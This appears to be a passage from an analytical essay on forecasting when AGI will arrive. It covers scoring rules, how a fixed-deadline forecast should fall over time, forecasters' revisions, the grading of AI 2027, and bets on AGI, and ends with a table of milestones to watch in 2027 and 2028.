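A forecaster who gave AGI by 2030 a 15 percent chance in mid-2025 and gives it the same chance today is claiming that the progress since then was hardly more likely if AGI is near than if it is far away. She might argue that reinforcement learning was bound to produce rapid gains on checkable tasks, and that models' weak judgement and failure to learn on the job are better evidence of how far away AGI is. But she should be able to show that she expected gains this large, or at least explain why they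 wouldn't have surprised her.

Someone who started between 2 and 6 percent, the starting range from several of Davidson's calculations, can reach 15 percent today more easily, because the same evidence brings her to about 15 after allowing for delay and error. Her number is defensible, but she has already had to raise her estimate a lot, and she will have to raise it again if the evidence keeps arriving at this rate. She must also be about 88 percent sure that present methods and ordinary improvements won't be enough, or else believe that they will be enough but take longer than three and a half years.

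## Checking the forecast before 2030

By July 2030, anyone will be able to score the forecasts of 15 and 60 percent against whether AGI has arrived. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better on both measures.

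| Forecast | Brier, AGI arrives | Brier, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI arrives | Logarithmic, no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the probability is 60 percent and says so expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she exaggerates to 90 percent, she expects 0.33. The rules differ most for forecasts near zero. If AGI arrives, a 1 percent forecast has a Brier score about a third worse than a 15 percent forecast, but a logarithmic score almost two and a half times as bad.

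Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2030 above 37.5 percent should expect the 60 percent forecast to get a better Brier score than the 15 percent forecast, and anyone below that should expect the reverse. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 35 percent. Both thresholds fall within the range of 26 to 43 percent, so present evidence doesn't clearly favor either forecast.

### What one outcome can show

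AGI arriving by 2030 would be four times as probable under the 60 percent forecast as under the 15 percent one, while AGI not arriving by then would be about twice as probable under the 15 percent forecast. Either result would be weak evidence of calibration, which takes many forecasts to measure. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 60 percent to each of 20 independent events, anywhere from 8 to 16 of them could easily happen.

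Interim predictions provide more evidence, and sooner. Suppose a forecaster with a short timeline gives each of ten milestones a 70 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, and one with a long timeline gives each 30 percent. If the milestones are independent and seven happen, that result is about 30 times as probable under the first forecaster's estimates as under the second's.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 came with very few interim predictions. Redwood Research treats it as a forecast of about 50 percent, so its failure alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. In November 2025, the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to fill in the interim predictions. On his schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would do virtually all research engineering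 by December. Greenblatt himself expected a speedup of perhaps 2x by early 2027.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift at AI companies was 2x, which is closer to Greenblatt's expectation than to the schedule. Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains, so a forecaster's conclusion depends on how much they trust self-reports.

### How a forecast ages

A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. With a constant annual hazard, 60 percent in July 2025 implies a 40 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 60 months. By December 2026, 43 months remain, so the probability should be

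1 − 0.4^(43/60) = 48%

if AGI has not arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The table extends this calculation and adds the peaked hazard from the discussion of computing power.

| Date, if AGI has not arrived | 60%, constant hazard | 60%, peaked hazard | 15%, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| December 2026 | 48% | 56% | 11% |
| December 2027 | 38% | 46% | 8% |
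| December 2028 | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| December 2029 | 10% | 9% | 2% |

A constant-hazard forecaster who still says 60 percent today is therefore claiming that the other evidence since July 2025 favored early AGI by about 1.6 to 1. For a forecaster who still says 15 percent, the ratio is about 1.4 to 1.

The range of 26 to 43 percent needs the same correction. It starts from 15 percent in mid-2025 and adds the evidence since then, but doesn't account for the 17 months without AGI. The corrected range is about 24 to 40 percent with the peaked hazard, which fits the expected slowdown in computing power, and about 20 to 35 percent with a constant hazard.

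The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce uncertainty about the date of AGI on average, but says the uncertainty could grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years.

Forecasters shouldn't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. If a forecaster is sure that next year's results will raise her forecast from 30 to 50 percent, she already has reason to say 50. The falling numbers in the table are consistent with this rule. In July 2025, the constant-hazard forecaster gave a 23 percent chance that AGI would arrive by December 2026, which would raise her forecast to 100 percent, and a 77 percent chance that it would not, which would lower her forecast to 48. The weighted average of the two is 60 percent, the same as her forecast in July 2025.

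A forecast should also move only a limited amount. If a forecaster at probability *p* reacts correctly to evidence, the squares of all her changes until the question resolves should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). At 40 percent, this is 0.24. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives his fast scenario 40 percent but says the number can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The squares of just four such moves add up to 0.25, so most of his daily variation must be noise.

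### How forecasters have revised

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut this to about 15 percent because much larger reinforcement learning runs had not produced a big jump. He had thought 8-hour time horizons were plausible by then, but GPT-5's was about 3.5 hours. He also lowered his probability for 2033 from 50 to 45 percent.

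The next models exceeded his expectations several times. By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 was back to about 26 percent. He had underestimated how well AI does on large programming jobs that are easy and cheap to check, where it can write its own tests and keep correcting its work. He had expected AI's time horizons on these jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now looked closer to 20 times as long. He still saw poor judgement from AI on other work and thought that its judgement was improving more slowly.

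In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their dates earlier, after moving them later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A long run of revisions in one direction is a worse sign than such reversals, because the forecaster could have predicted the next revision. 80,000 Hours reports that every group of experts has shortened its estimates dramatically over the last few years. This suggests that many of them reacted too little to new evidence each time, which gives a forecaster who relies on them a weak reason to use slightly earlier dates than theirs. The reason is weak because one run of unexpectedly good models could have caused most of the revisions.

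### Grading *AI 2027*

Few forecasts of AGI have as many interim predictions as *AI 2027*. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he and his colleagues began writing, though so much detail made the exact story unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the group raised this figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

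The two grades are not directly comparable, because the group dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power between them. The way it graded coding uplift also lowered the overall result. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR's trial with programmers came out. By its revised estimate, uplift in late 2025 was only about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a member of the group said that revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario.

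The group's largest error in August was its forecast of public attention to AI, on the survey measure it had chosen. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Neither error is much evidence about when AGI will arrive. The grade for pace matters more, because an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at 65 percent of the scenario's pace and in mid-2027 at 75 percent.

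Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen, and American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected. This is good evidence of skill, but people forget the scenarios that fail, so we don't know how many there were.

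### Failed predictions on both sides

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters generally overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, although Epoch AI doubts that they should revise their expectations much as a group. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had registered predictions in December 2024 reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI revenue.

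Several forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. Todd's forecast of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year was far too low. In November 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success and three hours at 80 percent by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both levels in the spring.

Sceptics have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In 2022, Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, Karpathy described them as a powerful alien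 tool. Early in 2026, Wiblin published an explanation of why timelines were getting longer, and it was out of date almost immediately.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was too optimistic about programming. He predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 and might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. Even inside Anthropic, the figure was only a little over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of code written by AI was also a poor measure to choose, because Anthropic employees reported working only 20 to 40 percent faster in 2025, when AI was writing a large share of the company's code.

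These failures don't show that either side is systematically wrong about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so those scores test their view. But someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work can expect rapid progress on them and still have a long timeline, so high scores give her no reason to shorten it.

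### Why bets settle so little

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu challenged people who thought dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favor with a 2030 deadline. One person took each bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. By then, Barnett had reviewed the criteria and thought nearly all of them were badly chosen.

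| Event in the bet | Barnett's later judgement |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Not a high bar, since guessing gives 25% |
| A training run of over 10^30 calculations or on $1 billion of hardware | Existing growth would easily have reached it |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
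| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had believed |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes | He still thought this was hard |
| Tesla's self-driving makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had misjudged what human-level driving means |

After losing the bet, Barnett still didn't expect AI to radically transform human life soon. His median date for that moved from about 2070 to 2047. A commenter thought he should now accept the claim he had bet against, but Barnett saw a large gap between good benchmark results and economic transformation. Most of the seven events were tests of narrow abilities, so the bet could settle a dispute about those abilities without settling the one about AGI.

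Refusing the bet didn't reveal much either. The 3 to 1 odds made sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure that two of the events would happen by 2030, while the post that prompted the offer had claimed only that short timelines were more than 30 percent likely. The taker risked $1,500 to win $500 almost eight years later, a return of under 4 percent a year.

Money is also a poor incentive if it loses value when the bettor wins. Suppose a dollar after AGI is worth a fraction *v* of what it would be worth otherwise, because AI has made most goods cheap or because everyone is dead. Someone who gives AGI a 60 percent chance should accept an even bet on it only if 0.6 × *v* is greater than 0.4. If *v* is below about 0.67, she should refuse the bet even though she expects to win.

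One solution is for the sceptic to pay the believer first. Commenters mentioned such a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid upfront and Yudkowsky pays him back if the world hasn't ended by 2030. For AGI, a sceptic could hand over $1,000 now and get back a larger sum if AGI has not arrived by the deadline. Ignoring interest, any repayment between about $1,180 and $2,500 looks profitable to both a sceptic who gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving by then and a believer who gives it 60 percent. However, the believer may be able to borrow more cheaply from a bank, and the sceptic has to trust her to repay. Besiroglu instead proposed a series of two-year contracts, which shortens the wait.

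A commenter who also offered to take the 2030 bet wanted it cancelled if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the commenter wasn't sure. Any bet on AGI that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to define in advance what counts as one.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The table lists observations that should change an estimate of AGI by mid-2030, with the view that each one tests.

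| Date | Observation | View it tests | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research without people | Anthropic expected this by early 2027, while Greenblatt gave it about 6% | Raise to near certainty | Lower very slightly |
| End of 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher exists | The AI Futures Project's forecasters thought this likely in November 2026 | Raise a lot | Lower moderately |
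| April 2028 | 80% time horizon of a work-month | METR's trend, if task length doubles every four months | Raise moderately | Lower moderately |
| End of 2028 | Coding uplift of 20x | 80,000 Hours cites a projection of the AI Futures Project's trend | Raise a lot | Lower moderately |
| End of 2028 | AI revenue of $1 trillion a year | Todd's revenue trend, at threefold yearly growth | Raise slightly | Lower slightly |
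| End of 2028 | AI managers run ordinary shops as profitably as people do | Sceptics expect AI to keep failing at messy work | Raise a lot | Lower slightly |
| End of 2028 | Mathematicians build on many concepts invented by AI | Benson-Tilsen predicts that this won't happen | Raise moderately | Lower slightly |

If Anthropic's deadline passes without success, that should barely weaken a forecast for 2030, because hardly anyone else expected success by that deadline. The end of 2027 matters more for anyone who has adopted the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of this month, December 2026, AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of years or even decades on large, easily checked programming jobs. His prediction will be hard to score because there is no standard set of such jobs.

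Wiblin describes experiments that would test the main disagreement about real work. In them, AI manages a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. As of July 2026 the AI managers were still failing, though less badly than before. Wiblin says that if such businesses competed successfully with human-run ones, it would be strong evidence to him that full AGI was close.

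A forecaster should write down now how likely each observation is if AGI arrives by mid-2030 and if it doesn't. If she chooses these likelihoods after seeing the result, she can justify almost any estimate. Suppose she gives AGI by mid-2030 a 33 percent chance, and thinks a work-month horizon by April 2028 is 70 percent likely if AGI arrives by then and 30 percent likely if it doesn't. Ignoring any change due to the passage of time, she should raise her estimate to 53 percent if models reach that horizon and lower it to 17 percent if they don't.

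The forecaster should also record whether anyone slowed development on purpose. If companies pause training for a year and models then fail to reach the work-month horizon on time, the delay lowers the chance of AGI by mid-2030 but gives little evidence that AGI is hard to build.
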